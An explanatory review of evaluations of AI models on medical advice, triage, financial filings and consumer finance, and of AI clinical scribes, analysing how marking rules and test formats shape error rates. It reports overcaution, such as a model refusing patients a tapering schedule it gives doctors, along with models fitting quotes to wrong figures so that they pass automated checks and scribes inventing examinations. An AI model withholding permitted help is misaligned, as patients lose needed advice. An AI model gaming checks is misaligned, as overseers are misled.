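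Average omission scores ranged from 0.79 for Claude to 2.28 for Llama, while commission scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.61. In one scenario, a patient asked how to taper off the sedative alprazolam with ten days' supply left and no doctor willing to prescribe more. Claude warned about stopping suddenly and suggested ways to get a prescription, but it refused all five times to give a tapering schedule. When a psychiatrist asked about the same situation, Claude gave a schedule all five times, with a warning that ten days was too short.

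Gringras checked for this pattern across five of the models, leaving out GPT-5.2. For actions where caution conflicts with medical need, the models gave patients 69% of what they should have and doctors 82%. For other actions, the figures were close, at 71% and 73%. The models probably hold back from patients, but the patients' and doctors' questions also differed in wording and some clinical details, so the asker's profession may not explain the whole gap.

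The number of harmful omissions found depended heavily on how the answers were marked. Claude Opus 4.6 marked a sample of answers using a detailed protocol, and Gemini 3 Flash marked the same answers using a simpler rubric. Of 551 answers in which Claude found a harmful omission, Gemini gave 477 a perfect omission score. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with Gemini about as well as they agreed with each other, so the gap was not simply due to Gemini misapplying the rubric. Gringras attributes it to the rubric itself, which is lenient toward refusals that point the patient to usable help.

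Blank answers also affected the ranking. GPT-5.2 returned some, nearly always because it hit the test's length limit, and each counted as the worst possible omission. Its average was 1.13 with the blanks included. Without them it was 0.64, which would be the best of the six. A blank answer is useless to a patient, but it is a different fault from withholding advice, and a longer limit might fix it.

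### Diagnosis with incomplete information

Written cases usually supply all the important facts at once, while a doctor has to gather them. Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a 2026 study in *JAMA Network Open* that gave 29 published cases to 21 LLMs in stages. The models first received the patient's age, sex and symptoms, then examination and laboratory results. Medical students marked their answers at each stage.

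Every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when it had all the information. But every model failed more than 80% of the time when asked early on to list the conditions worth testing for. The models received the next batch of facts whatever they answered, so a poor list did not lead them to order the wrong tests, as it might in a clinic. The final success rate is therefore weak evidence of how they would do if they had to run the whole investigation.

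The 80% failure rate in the *JAMA Network Open* study depends on how strictly the lists of possible diagnoses are graded. In the Boston trial of Google's AMIE chatbot, the list missed the patient's final diagnosis only 10% of the time. Including the right answer is an easier standard than giving an appropriate list, and the two tests used different patients and systems. The models in the *JAMA Network Open* study are also old by now. Grok 4 and GPT-5 scored highest on its overall measure, with 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lowest, with 64%.

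### Chatbots and emergencies

Many people ask a chatbot whether they need a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a poll by the health policy group KFF in which 32% of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Deciding how urgently someone needs care is called triage, and when a chatbot does it, its errors can reach the patient without a doctor reviewing them first.

OpenAI launched the consumer service ChatGPT Health in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether friends had played down the symptoms. For each version, the chatbot had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency department. In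 emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%).

Those 64 responses came from only four cases, which covered two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In some asthma answers, the chatbot identified an early sign of failing breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. It made no such errors in 128 responses about textbook emergencies such as stroke, so the error rate across all 192 responses is 17%. Neither this rate nor the rate for the 64 responses alone estimates how often the service misses emergencies among its users, because that depends on which emergencies they have.

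The crisis warnings were a clearer failure. A banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses when a patient described suicidal thoughts, but in none when the same patient also reported normal laboratory results. Normal results don't make suicidal thoughts less dangerous, so the banner should still have appeared.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argued that the test format had influenced the emergency result. They gave the 60 cases, without the 16 variations, to six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health itself. The table compares three of their formats:

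| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low | All answers in the accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% | 81.8% |
| Like a patient's message | Free text | 50% | 78.7% |
| Like a patient's message | One of four letters | 21% | 84.4% |

When the models answered in free text, overall accuracy barely changed, but the emergency error rate tripled. In every one of those emergency errors, the model recommended getting care the same day. The four-level scale has no same-day option, and the LLMs that graded the answers put them under "24 to 48 hours." Same-day care could still be too slow for some of these patients, but it is much safer than waiting two days.

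Free text sometimes makes the results look better. On an asthma case that the researchers wrote, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency department in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore recommend that people who make safety claims report how much the result changes with the format.

Newer systems still make these errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports how models answered questions about breathing problems. In the 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. These samples are small, so the Wilson intervals are wide, from about 3% to 19% for ChatGPT-5.5 and from about 13% to 35% for Grok 4.1.

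A model's accuracy depends partly on the mix of cases in the test. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six models on 50 cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care, and the models averaged 89% accuracy. A chatbot that sent every patient to the emergency department would have scored 50% on this test, but it would score far lower among the general public, whose complaints are mostly minor.

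Users also can't rely on a chatbot to signal when it might be wrong. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots rated their own confidence as high in 95.6% of answers, including all 23 in which they underrated a psychiatric emergency.

### From written cases to patients

Most of these tests send one message and grade one reply, but a real conversation can go better or worse. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect worse, because patients leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a chatbot can ask questions. In their emergency cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient was supposed to check or report, such as whether a symptom was getting worse. A single reply can't show whether the chatbot would have given the right advice once the patient responded, a limitation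 that *CARE-Bench* also stresses.

A doctor who reads the advice may also order a test it left out or ignore a bad suggestion. Suppose the advice could cause severe harm in 10% of cases, the doctor fails to correct it in half of those, and one in five of the patients affected is injured. The injury rate is then 1%. Tests on written cases measure only the first of these rates. If another system's advice could cause severe harm in 5% of the same cases, that system probably gives better advice for similar patients, but how many injuries it would prevent depends on the doctors and patients who use it.

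## Tests of AI on financial questions and advice

Researchers can grade factual questions about finance against an answer key, but they usually need experts to mark advice on pensions or debt. For saving and investing, they can also simulate how much money people would have years later if they followed the advice. AI tends to look worst when markers require a complete answer, and best when a simulation compares its advice with how people manage their money now.

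### Looking up figures in company filings

Public companies in the US report their finances in long filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early test of whether LLMs could read these filings. It has 10,231 questions about 40 companies, such as what Boeing's cost of goods sold was in 2022.

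The researchers tested four LLMs in 16 setups on 150 of the questions. They marked each of the 2,400 answers by hand as correct, incorrect or a failure to answer. They accepted small rounding differences, but marked a right number as incorrect if the reasoning behind it contradicted the filing. The table shows five of the setups.

| Model and setup | Correct | Incorrect | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
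| Llama 2, searching all the filings | 29 | 104 | 17 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching all the filings | 29 | 20 | 101 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, searching only the right filing | 75 | 17 | 58 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with the filing in its prompt | 118 | 26 | 6 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, with only the relevant pages | 128 | 22 | 0 |

When Llama 2 and GPT-4-Turbo had to search all the filings, each failed to answer 121 of the 150 questions correctly, or 81%. Llama 2 gave a wrong answer to 69% of the questions and GPT-4-Turbo to only 13%, and the other failures were refusals. Of the questions they answered, Llama 2 got 78% wrong and GPT-4-Turbo 41%. A single failure rate does not show the most important difference between the two models, because an analyst will notice a refusal and look up the figure but may put a wrong figure in a report.

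The headline on Confino's *A startup tested if ChatGPT and other AI chatbots could understand SEC filings* (2023) gives a single failure rate of about 70%, although the article reports wrong answers and refusals separately. The 70% matches Llama 2's rate of wrong answers when it searched all the filings, but GPT-4-Turbo failed only 21% of the time with the filing in its prompt.

Fewer refusals can also mean more wrong answers. With the filing in its prompt, GPT-4-Turbo left 95 fewer questions unanswered than when it relied on a search of all the filings, but it gave six more wrong answers. That is an improvement unless an unnoticed wrong answer does more than about 16 times as much harm as an unanswered question. It probably doesn't in a first look at a company, but it might for a figure in a loan contract.

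The scores also depended on where the question appeared in the prompt. GPT-4-Turbo answered about 79% of questions correctly when the question came after the filing, and 25% when it came before.

These models are now long out of date, but recent papers such as *AgenticRAG* (2026) still use the same 150 questions. *Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (2026), which introduces a newer set of 999 items on banks' financial indicators, reports that only those 150 are public. The 150 questions have been online since 2023, so a recent model may have memorized the answers, and a high score is now weaker evidence of ability than it was in 2023.

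### Wrong figures that pass an automatic check

*Show Your Work* (Nandula, 2026) avoided old questions by using 45 large US companies' latest filings, nearly all from 2026. The answer key came from machine-readable tags that the companies attach to their figures. For each of 1,000 questions, an LLM received three pages and had to give the figure, the page number and an exact quote containing the figure. A program then checked that the quote was on the page and contained the figure.

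The ten models in the main comparison were small enough for an organization to run on a single graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest commercial systems. On the 875 questions whose answers were on the pages, accuracy ranged from 17.1% to 82.7%. The table compares the most and least accurate models with Microsoft's Phi-4, which gave the largest number of wrong answers that passed every check. The last column is calculated from the other two.

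| Model | Correct, of 875 questions | Wrong, but passed every check | Share of passing answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 82.7% | 36 | 5% |
| Phi-4 | 57.3% | 151 | 23% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 17.1% | 70 | 32% |

OLMo produced fewer undetected errors than Phi-4, but only because so few of its answers passed. Nearly a third of the OLMo answers that passed were wrong.

The other 125 questions asked for figures that were not on the pages, so the correct answer was "not found." The models gave that answer between 78% and 100% of the time. A model that always replied "not found" would score 100% on these questions, so the result is useful only alongside accuracy on the remaining questions.

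Across the ten models, 57% of the undetected errors had the right digits but the wrong scale or unit, such as thousands instead of millions. Another 30% came from the wrong column or period on the right line. The check can't catch either kind, because the quote is genuine. In one case, Qwen had to find a nine-month change in Bank of America's derivatives. The correct answer was $3,145 million, but Qwen took −$2,874 million from the next column, an error of about $6 billion.

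Allowing a second attempt didn't solve this. When the program showed a model which check it had failed, accuracy rose by up to 3.9 percentage points, but the number of undetected errors never fell, and for four models it rose significantly. Phi-4 retried 177 answers, and 16 became wrong answers that passed the checks. Nandula warns that a model may find a quote to fit a wrong figure.

Letting models reason at length before answering worked better. It reduced undetected errors for all five models in the main comparison that could do it, although one reduction was not statistically significant. Qwen's undetected errors fell from 36 to 16. Its accuracy also fell, from 82.7% to 74.6%, because it often reached the length limit and 88 questions ended with no usable answer. As with GPT-5.2's blank medical answers, a longer limit might fix much of that.

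### How an early mistake spreads

A misread figure does more damage when an AI agent uses it in later steps. Suppose an agent is preparing a loan file for a company with $400 million of debt and annual earnings of $100 million. The debt is four times earnings, which might make a lender cautious. If the agent reads the debt as $400,000, it calculates a ratio of 0.004, concludes that the company owes almost nothing and recommends a larger loan. The recommendation is useless, even though the agent's only mistake was misreading the debt.

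Using a figure from the wrong column can be harder to spot than getting the scale wrong. If the company owed $300 million a year earlier and the agent uses that figure, the ratio is 3. A reviewer would probably question a ratio of 0.004, but 3 looks plausible.

Errors can cancel out. An agent that reads both debt and earnings as thousands instead of millions still gets the correct ratio of debt to earnings, so a test that grades only the ratio would miss both errors. The agent might then use the same debt figure to set the size of the loan, and that result would be wrong. A useful test of a long financial task should therefore grade the intermediate figures as well as the conclusion.

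### Saturn's test of consumer advice

The UK company Saturn, which sells AI software to financial advice firms, tested 18 AI models on 121 questions about topics such as pensions, tax, debt and savings. Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports an average error rate of 57% across 17 of the models, leaving out one that its maker had retired.

Under Saturn's marking rule, an answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline (Randall, 2026, *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*). An accurate answer that left out one of them failed, as did an answer that invented a tax rule.

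Randall also gives a partial breakdown of the failures. The right-hand column below shows the breakdown as shares of all answers, assuming Saturn recorded one reason for each failure.

| Reason for failing | Share of failures | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Left out a required figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented a rule | 6.1% | 3.5% |
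| Used outdated guidance | 2.3% | 1.3% |
| Other reasons | 36.1% | 21% |

Omissions account for at least 55.5% of the failures. If Saturn had passed those answers, the failure rate would have been about 25% instead of 57%. That rate could be even lower, because some of the "other reasons" may also be omissions, such as missing warnings. Invented rules and outdated guidance together affected about 5% of answers. The share of answers that were wrong, not just incomplete, was therefore probably between 5% and 25%, though it could be higher if some of the incomplete answers also contained false statements.

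The 57% figure is still valid, because an omission can be expensive. A person who never hears about a tax deadline may lose as much as one who hears the wrong date. But the all-or-nothing rule doesn't separate costly omissions from trivial ones. In NOHARM, the medical advice test, physicians rated how harmful each omission would be, which makes its severe errors easier to interpret.

The strict rule also helps to explain why models did worse on complex questions. Models failed 88% of the hard questions, which combined several tax rules with precise figures, compared with 46% of the easiest ones, which needed no calculation. According to Professional Adviser's *AI models give inaccurate financial advice 57% of the time* (2026), some models failed 99% of the hard ones. A model with an independent 90% chance of including each required item would pass 73% of questions with three items but only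 35% of questions with ten. Longer checklists could therefore account for some of the gap between easy and hard questions, even if the model handled each item equally well.

The 57% also depends on which models Saturn chose. Free models failed 63% of the time and paid ones 49%. The best model, Claude Opus 5 with reasoning, failed 39% of the time, and the free Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 82%. An average that gives each model equal weight doesn't show how often consumers receive a failing answer, because some models have far more users than others.

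Saturn asked each question five times, producing more than 10,000 answers. Like NOHARM's variants of each case, the repeats add less information than new questions would. If a model passed or failed each question all five times, its 605 answers would give only as much information as 121. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5 would then be about 9 percentage points either way, compared with 4 if all its answers were independent.

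Some of the mistakes could do serious damage. *Your AI Advisor Is Wrong 57% of the Time* (Chen, 2026) reports that pension advice from Claude Haiku 4.5 could have led to a £17,500 tax charge, and that a Gemini model wrongly told a borrower that a break from mortgage payments would not affect their credit score. These examples do not show how often errors are that expensive.

Saturn has a commercial interest in the result. Its customers are advice firms, which compete with free chatbots, and Chen reports that Saturn has pressed the UK regulator to bring AI financial advice under regulation. This interest is a reason to look closely at the marking rule, which Saturn chose, but it doesn't mean the models' mistakes weren't real. The headline figures also lack a human baseline, so they don't show how many advisers would include every required item.

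### Which? and partial credit

The UK consumer organization Which? gives AI tools partial credit for their answers. In September 2025 its experts marked six tools for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which includes warning people to seek professional advice. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. The 40 questions covered law, health and travel as well as money.

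In one question, the researchers deliberately included an error, asking how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance when the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot both missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules. Checking only the facts stated in an answer might not reveal this problem, because the answer could contain sound investment principles and still be dangerous.

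A later Which? test covered only personal finance. Josh Wilson, a Which? data journalist interviewed in Rowe's *Can AI replace financial advice?*, put 15 common questions to five tools. Specialists scored each answer out of 20 on each of five criteria. Gemini scored highest for accuracy, at 67%, and ChatGPT and Perplexity scored lowest, at 58%. That gap is 27 of the 300 points available for accuracy, so two very bad answers could account for it.

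An accuracy score of 67% does not mean that a third of the answers were wrong. If each of ten answers contained four of the five facts a reader needs, a marker who gives partial credit might award 80% for accuracy, but all ten would fail under Saturn's rule. Which? and Saturn could therefore publish very different figures for identical answers.

The tools did well on general questions, such as how equity release (borrowing against a home in later life) works, but badly on questions whose answers change often. Some recommended savings accounts that didn't exist. They also struggled when the question left out the country. When asked about travel insurance for existing medical conditions, ChatGPT and Gemini said that insurers ask about the past 60 to 180 days, and ChatGPT cited US websites. UK insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years.

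Whether that counts as the tool's error depends on what a tester thinks a user should have to specify. Wilson deliberately didn't name the country, and many real users wouldn't name it either. The technology companies replied that they got different answers when they tried the questions. Wilson accepted that the test captured answers from only one point in time, but argued that anyone else could receive the same bad answers. That is a fair warning about possible harm, although one run of 15 questions can't show how common such answers are.

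### AI and human investment advice

A marker can check whether advice breaks a tax rule, but there is no agreed correct answer for how much risk an investor should take. *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk* (King's Business School, 2026) describes a study that used professional advisers as the baseline. The researchers asked 190 advisers and nine LLMs to choose from seven portfolios with different levels of risk and return for the same ten fictional wealthy clients.

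Most of the AI setups chose safer portfolios than the advisers, though some newer models recommended more risk. The most cautious setup would have turned £100,000 into about £189,100 over 20 years, compared with £230,700 under the average human recommendation. The university's summary rounds this difference to "up to £42,000", a figure that applies only to the most cautious setup.

A small difference in annual growth explains the large gap between the two totals, which imply growth of about 3.2% a year for the cautious AI portfolio and 4.3% for the human one. A typical adviser's fee of 1% a year is therefore enough to nearly remove the human portfolio's advantage, reducing its total to about £190,300. If the fee is above 1.03% a year, the investor ends up with more money using even the most cautious AI setup, which the researchers assumed to be free.

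Choosing a safer portfolio isn't necessarily an error, because some clients will accept lower returns in exchange for less volatility. The researchers criticized the extra caution because it sacrificed growth while barely reducing long-term volatility. The human advisers, by contrast, tended to project their own investment preferences onto clients, especially when recommending riskier portfolios.

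Average results can also hide bad advice. Suppose half the clients should have the second-safest of seven portfolios and half the second-riskiest. A model that gives everyone the middle portfolio has the right average but is wrong for every client. This matters because most of the AI setups responded less than the advisers did to differences between clients. One GPT-5.2 setup closely matched the overall spread of human recommendations, but that doesn't show that it gave each client the right portfolio.

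### A simulated lifetime of AI advice

In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) compared AI advice with what people do on their own. The researchers, from MIT and Stanford, asked 1,000 US adults to describe their finances and write questions about spending, saving and investing. One asked where to invest $50 and then $25 a month, according to Vereckey in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*.

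The researchers then simulated people's lives from their early twenties to about 90. For each year of a simulated life, they took a question from a survey respondent of similar age, income and job status, and replaced the respondent's figures with the simulated person's. GPT-5.2 answered, and a second LLM turned its advice into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation applied pay changes, job losses and market returns before the next year's question.

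Blumberg (2026), in *What AI Tells People Seeking Low-Cost Financial Advice*, reports that virtually all the simulated people who followed the advice had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30, while about 40% of the survey respondents had less than that. Nearly all the simulated people also invested in diversified stock funds and reduced their share of stocks after age 45, as standard economic theory recommends. The results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

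The advice still contained mistakes by the standards of the same theory. Under it, people who had lost their jobs would cut spending sharply even when they had enough savings to avoid it, and retired people would spend their savings too slowly. Investments would drift with the market instead of being returned to the intended mix. When the researchers wrote more detailed questions, the spending advice improved but the drift did not.

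Wrong advice can still help, because error is measured against the best possible decision and benefit against what the person would otherwise do. Suppose someone should save 10% of her pay but saves only 2%, and a chatbot recommends 14%. A strict marker would fail that answer for being 4 percentage points too high. But she currently saves 8 points too little, so following the advice would bring her closer to the right amount.

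This argument doesn't apply to every error. Someone who follows a false pension rule may face a large tax charge that they would have avoided by doing nothing, which is much worse than the small loss of comfort from saving slightly too much. The simulation covered broad choices about spending, saving and investing, while many of Saturn's questions depended on exact rules, so AI could plausibly improve most people's saving habits and still be a poor guide to pension tax.

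The simulation probably overstates the benefit. It assumes people follow the advice every year of their lives, but compares them with real people, many of whom already know they should save more. Some of the difference therefore comes from willpower, not better information. The model also leaves out decisions about housing, insurance and credit, where bad advice could do harm.

More wealth doesn't always mean better advice either. Many simulated people retired with more than $1 million, partly because the AI advised them to put off spending to an unusual degree. Someone who lives frugally and dies with most of that money unspent may have been better off saving less.

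The researchers also tested for uneven treatment, which didn't require deciding what the right advice was. They added either "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to otherwise identical questions, and the model recommended that women hold a smaller share in stocks. The stated gender explained about a third of the gap between men and women in the recommended share of diversified stock funds. The rest came from differences in what men and women wrote. Overall, questions written by women led to about 4% less wealth at age 60, according to MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* (2026).

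Some difference between the recommendations for women and men could be reasonable, because women live longer on average and may prefer less risk, but the response should then explain that assumption. If the same adjustment comes from a stereotype in the training data, it is a fault. The recommendations alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Finance compared with other fields

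Saturn and NOHARM can't show that AI is worse at finance than at medicine, even though Saturn's failure rate was 57% and NOHARM's rates of potential severe harm were all below 25%. Saturn counted any missing item as a failure, while NOHARM's rates include only severe errors.

Comparing fields fairly requires at least the same models and the same marking rule. Which? came close in its 2025 test, which asked the same tools about money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. It found mistakes in all four areas. Gemini advised withholding money from a builder who did a bad job, which could put the customer in breach of contract, and Meta AI advised against vaping as a way to quit smoking, contrary to National Health Service recommendations. However, the published scores combine all the areas, so readers can use them to rank the tools but not to tell whether money and health answers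 were worse than the others.

Separate scores would still not account for differences in difficulty. If a tool scored 60% on pension tax and 75% on refunds for delayed flights, the pension questions might have been harder. Giving the same questions to professionals in each field would help to check this. If pension advisers also scored 60% and consumer lawyers scored 95%, the tool would have matched the professionals on pension tax but fallen 20 points short of them on flight refunds, despite its higher score there.

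## Expert review of AI notes and medication checks

To measure errors in AI-written notes of doctors' consultations and AI advice about a particular patient's medicines, researchers have the system do the task on real or recorded cases, then have reviewers search its output for mistakes. Reviewers are needed because this work, unlike most test questions, has no marking scheme.

Patient records rarely supply the right answer. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) first checked whether past medication reviews in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) could serve as a reference standard. Patients' medicines changed within three months after 30.8% of the reviews that had recorded a problem, and after 30.2% of those that had recorded none. The records didn't show which patients needed a change, so the researchers had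 a clinician judge each case.

### An audit of three AI scribes

Fox and colleagues audited three commercial AI scribes, which they call A, B and C. They ran 142 consultations through them: 57 British recordings of real doctors with actors playing patients, 45 simulated American visits and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote. Scribes B and C received audio and produced one note per consultation. Scribe A received transcripts and produced two notes for each, in different formats. Three notes were missing, which left 565.

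AI models did almost all of the reviewing:

1. Claude Opus 5 compared every note with its transcript 12 times. In 11 of these passes it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose, and in the last it looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors.
2. The same model rated their importance. The researchers kept the 5,898 that it rated medium or high.
3. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 separately reviewed each of these, with instructions to reject it if the note was at all defensible. They both upheld 423 and both rejected 4,663.
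4. GPT-5.4 decided the 812 cases on which they disagreed, and upheld 195.

That left 618 errors in 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total. Nobody checked the 7,780 possible errors that Claude Opus 5 rated unimportant, and the count excludes any error that was not found in any of the 12 passes.

Some of the errors could be dangerous. Two of the scribes recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. In one call, the doctor said that an examination was impossible, but the note included an examination section describing the patient's rash. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another note recorded a paracetamol dose of one 500 mg tablet at a time, when the doctor had allowed two.

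The test setup partly caused other errors. The scribes had no access to patient records, and they often made up a patient's name or sex when it wasn't clear from the recording. One scribe named a patient "Gemzar," which is a brand of chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. A scribe connected to a hospital's records might avoid many of these errors, but the audit didn't test that.

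The panel upheld 32.2% of the alleged wrong doses but only 6.1% of the alleged omissions, because a wrong dose is easier to prove. A dose can be checked against the transcript, while leaving something out can be a reasonable choice. Omissions made up 23.1% of the audit's errors, compared with 54% to 86% in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues cite. The panel also did not count a fact as omitted if it appeared anywhere in the note, even in the wrong section. This explained 10 of the 40 rejected omissions that the researchers examined.

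AI reviewers are also bad at noticing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight kinds of AI reviewer would rate a flawed note below a clean version of the same note. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection, the reviewers scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. They did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The audit's low share of omissions is therefore weak evidence that scribes rarely leave things out.

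### The same notes under a different instruction

The audit's main experiment measured how much the review standard affects the result. Fox and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 possible errors in 115 of the notes again. They gave it the same notes and transcripts but replaced the strict instruction with a lenient one, which was to uphold an error if a reasonable reviewer would want it corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

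| Reviewer | Instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The lenient review upheld every error the full panel had, plus 889 more. Many of the extra errors were real but minor. For example, the panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading, while the lenient review upheld 88.5%.

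The strict and lenient instructions measure different things, so neither gives the true error rate, and a scribe could do well under one and badly under the other. The strict rate estimates how many notes contain a mistake that nobody could reasonably defend, which matters most for patient safety. The lenient rate estimates how many notes a careful doctor would want to edit, which matters more to a clinic that hopes to save time.

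The measured error rate also depended on which model reviewed the notes. Under the same strict instruction, GPT-5.5 found errors in about twice as many notes as Claude Opus 5 did. A hospital using only GPT-5.5 would have concluded that more than half of the notes were faulty.

*Beyond Literal Summarization* (Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in notes on 100 consultations. The average rate of invented content was 35.2% when an AI reviewer counted anything not explicitly in the transcript as invented, and 9.1% when it accepted reasonable medical inferences. Under the literal rule, a probable stomach ulcer listed in a note counts as invented if the patient mentioned burning pain and antacids but nobody said "ulcer."

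Human reviewers found a rate of 10.4% in these notes, and the researchers, who work for the documentation company Augnito, conclude that the 9.1% is close to correct. That conclusion is too strong, because two reviewers can report similar averages while objecting to different statements. The second AI reviewer also had a medical reference database and checked each claim against every section of the note, so the instruction may not explain the whole drop.

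### How far reviewers agree

Two clinicians checked samples of the audit's results without knowing which errors the AI panel had upheld. Fox, a physician and the paper's lead author, judged 20 of 21 upheld errors to be real. The other, an independent clinician, agreed with all 12 errors in a separate sample. These checks support the claim that most of the 618 errors are real, though they covered only 33 of them.

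The clinicians also saw 13 errors that the panel had rated highly important but rejected, and they judged all 13 to be genuine. By their standard, the audit's 31.3% is probably too low. But they rejected only one of the 46 items they saw, and the researchers hadn't planted any false ones, so the clinicians may have tended to agree with whatever someone had flagged.

Other studies that Fox and colleagues cite support this concern. In one, by a scribe vendor, clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Clinicians may overlook an error when they search alone but agree that it is an error once someone points it out. In another study, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

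Agreement needs this correction for chance because two reviewers who reject nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they read. In the audit, Claude Opus 5 rejected 90.6% of the possible errors and GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3%. If they had done so at random, both would have rejected 0.906 × 0.813, or 73.7%, and both would have upheld 0.094 × 0.187, or 1.8%. They would have agreed on about 75.4% by luck. They actually agreed on 86.2%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible:

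kappa = (0.862 − 0.754) / (1 − 0.754) = 0.44

That is moderate agreement, and a good deal less impressive than 86.2% suggests.

Fox works for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI and would benefit if hospitals decided that scribes need outside evaluation. The researchers didn't use their own product in the audit, and they published their instructions and all 618 errors with evidence from the transcripts. They withheld the scribes' notes because of those products' terms of use, so outsiders can repeat the method but can't fully check the original result.

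### Errors per sentence, and errors in human notes

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) found invented content in 1.47% of note sentences. The researchers worked for Tortus AI, which makes a product that drafts clinical notes. They recruited 50 doctors to review 450 notes, nearly all generated with GPT-4. The notes came from 18 experiments, each using 25 consultation transcripts. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript, and every sentence of the transcript against the note. A senior clinician settled their disagreements.

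The 1.47% is 191 invented sentences out of the 12,999 in the notes. The doctors also found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences, or 3.45%, held relevant information missing from the note. The omission rate is only a little over twice the invention rate, but there were about nine times as many omissions. The rates differ less than the counts because omissions are divided by the number of sentences in the transcripts, which are much longer than the notes and include greetings and small talk. More small talk would lower the omission rate even if the note were no better.

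*Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) quotes both percentages as if they shared one denominator, the nearly 13,000 note sentences. That would mean about 450 omissions instead of 1,712.

The same problem affects the comparison of severity. The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. They rated 44% of the inventions major but only 16.7% of the omissions, and Asgari and colleagues emphasize that a single invention is more likely to cause harm than a single omission. But the doctors found 286 major omissions and 84 major inventions, so a hospital that wanted to prevent the most major errors would start with the omissions.

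The 1.47% also combines good and bad versions of the system, so it doesn't describe any version that a clinic would have used. In one experiment, GPT-4 broke the transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them, which produced 54 of the 191 inventions. In another series of experiments, better instructions reduced major omissions from 61 to none in 25 notes.

Human notes also contain errors. Clinicians wrote the notes in one of the 18 experiments, and reviewers found slightly more inventions in them than in the AI notes, but fewer omissions. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, reviewers who didn't know which notes came from AI flagged invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same 97 visits. The researchers had ties to Suki, the company whose scribe they tested.

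The 31% rate for AI notes looks much less alarming next to the 20% rate for physicians' notes. The 20% could mean that physicians invent things in a fifth of their notes, that the reviewers counted some reasonable inferences as inventions, or some of both. The physicians also wrote from recordings of other doctors' patients, so they may have made mistakes that the treating doctor would have avoided. Only one physician wrote the notes in each specialty, so the human baseline comes from five people.

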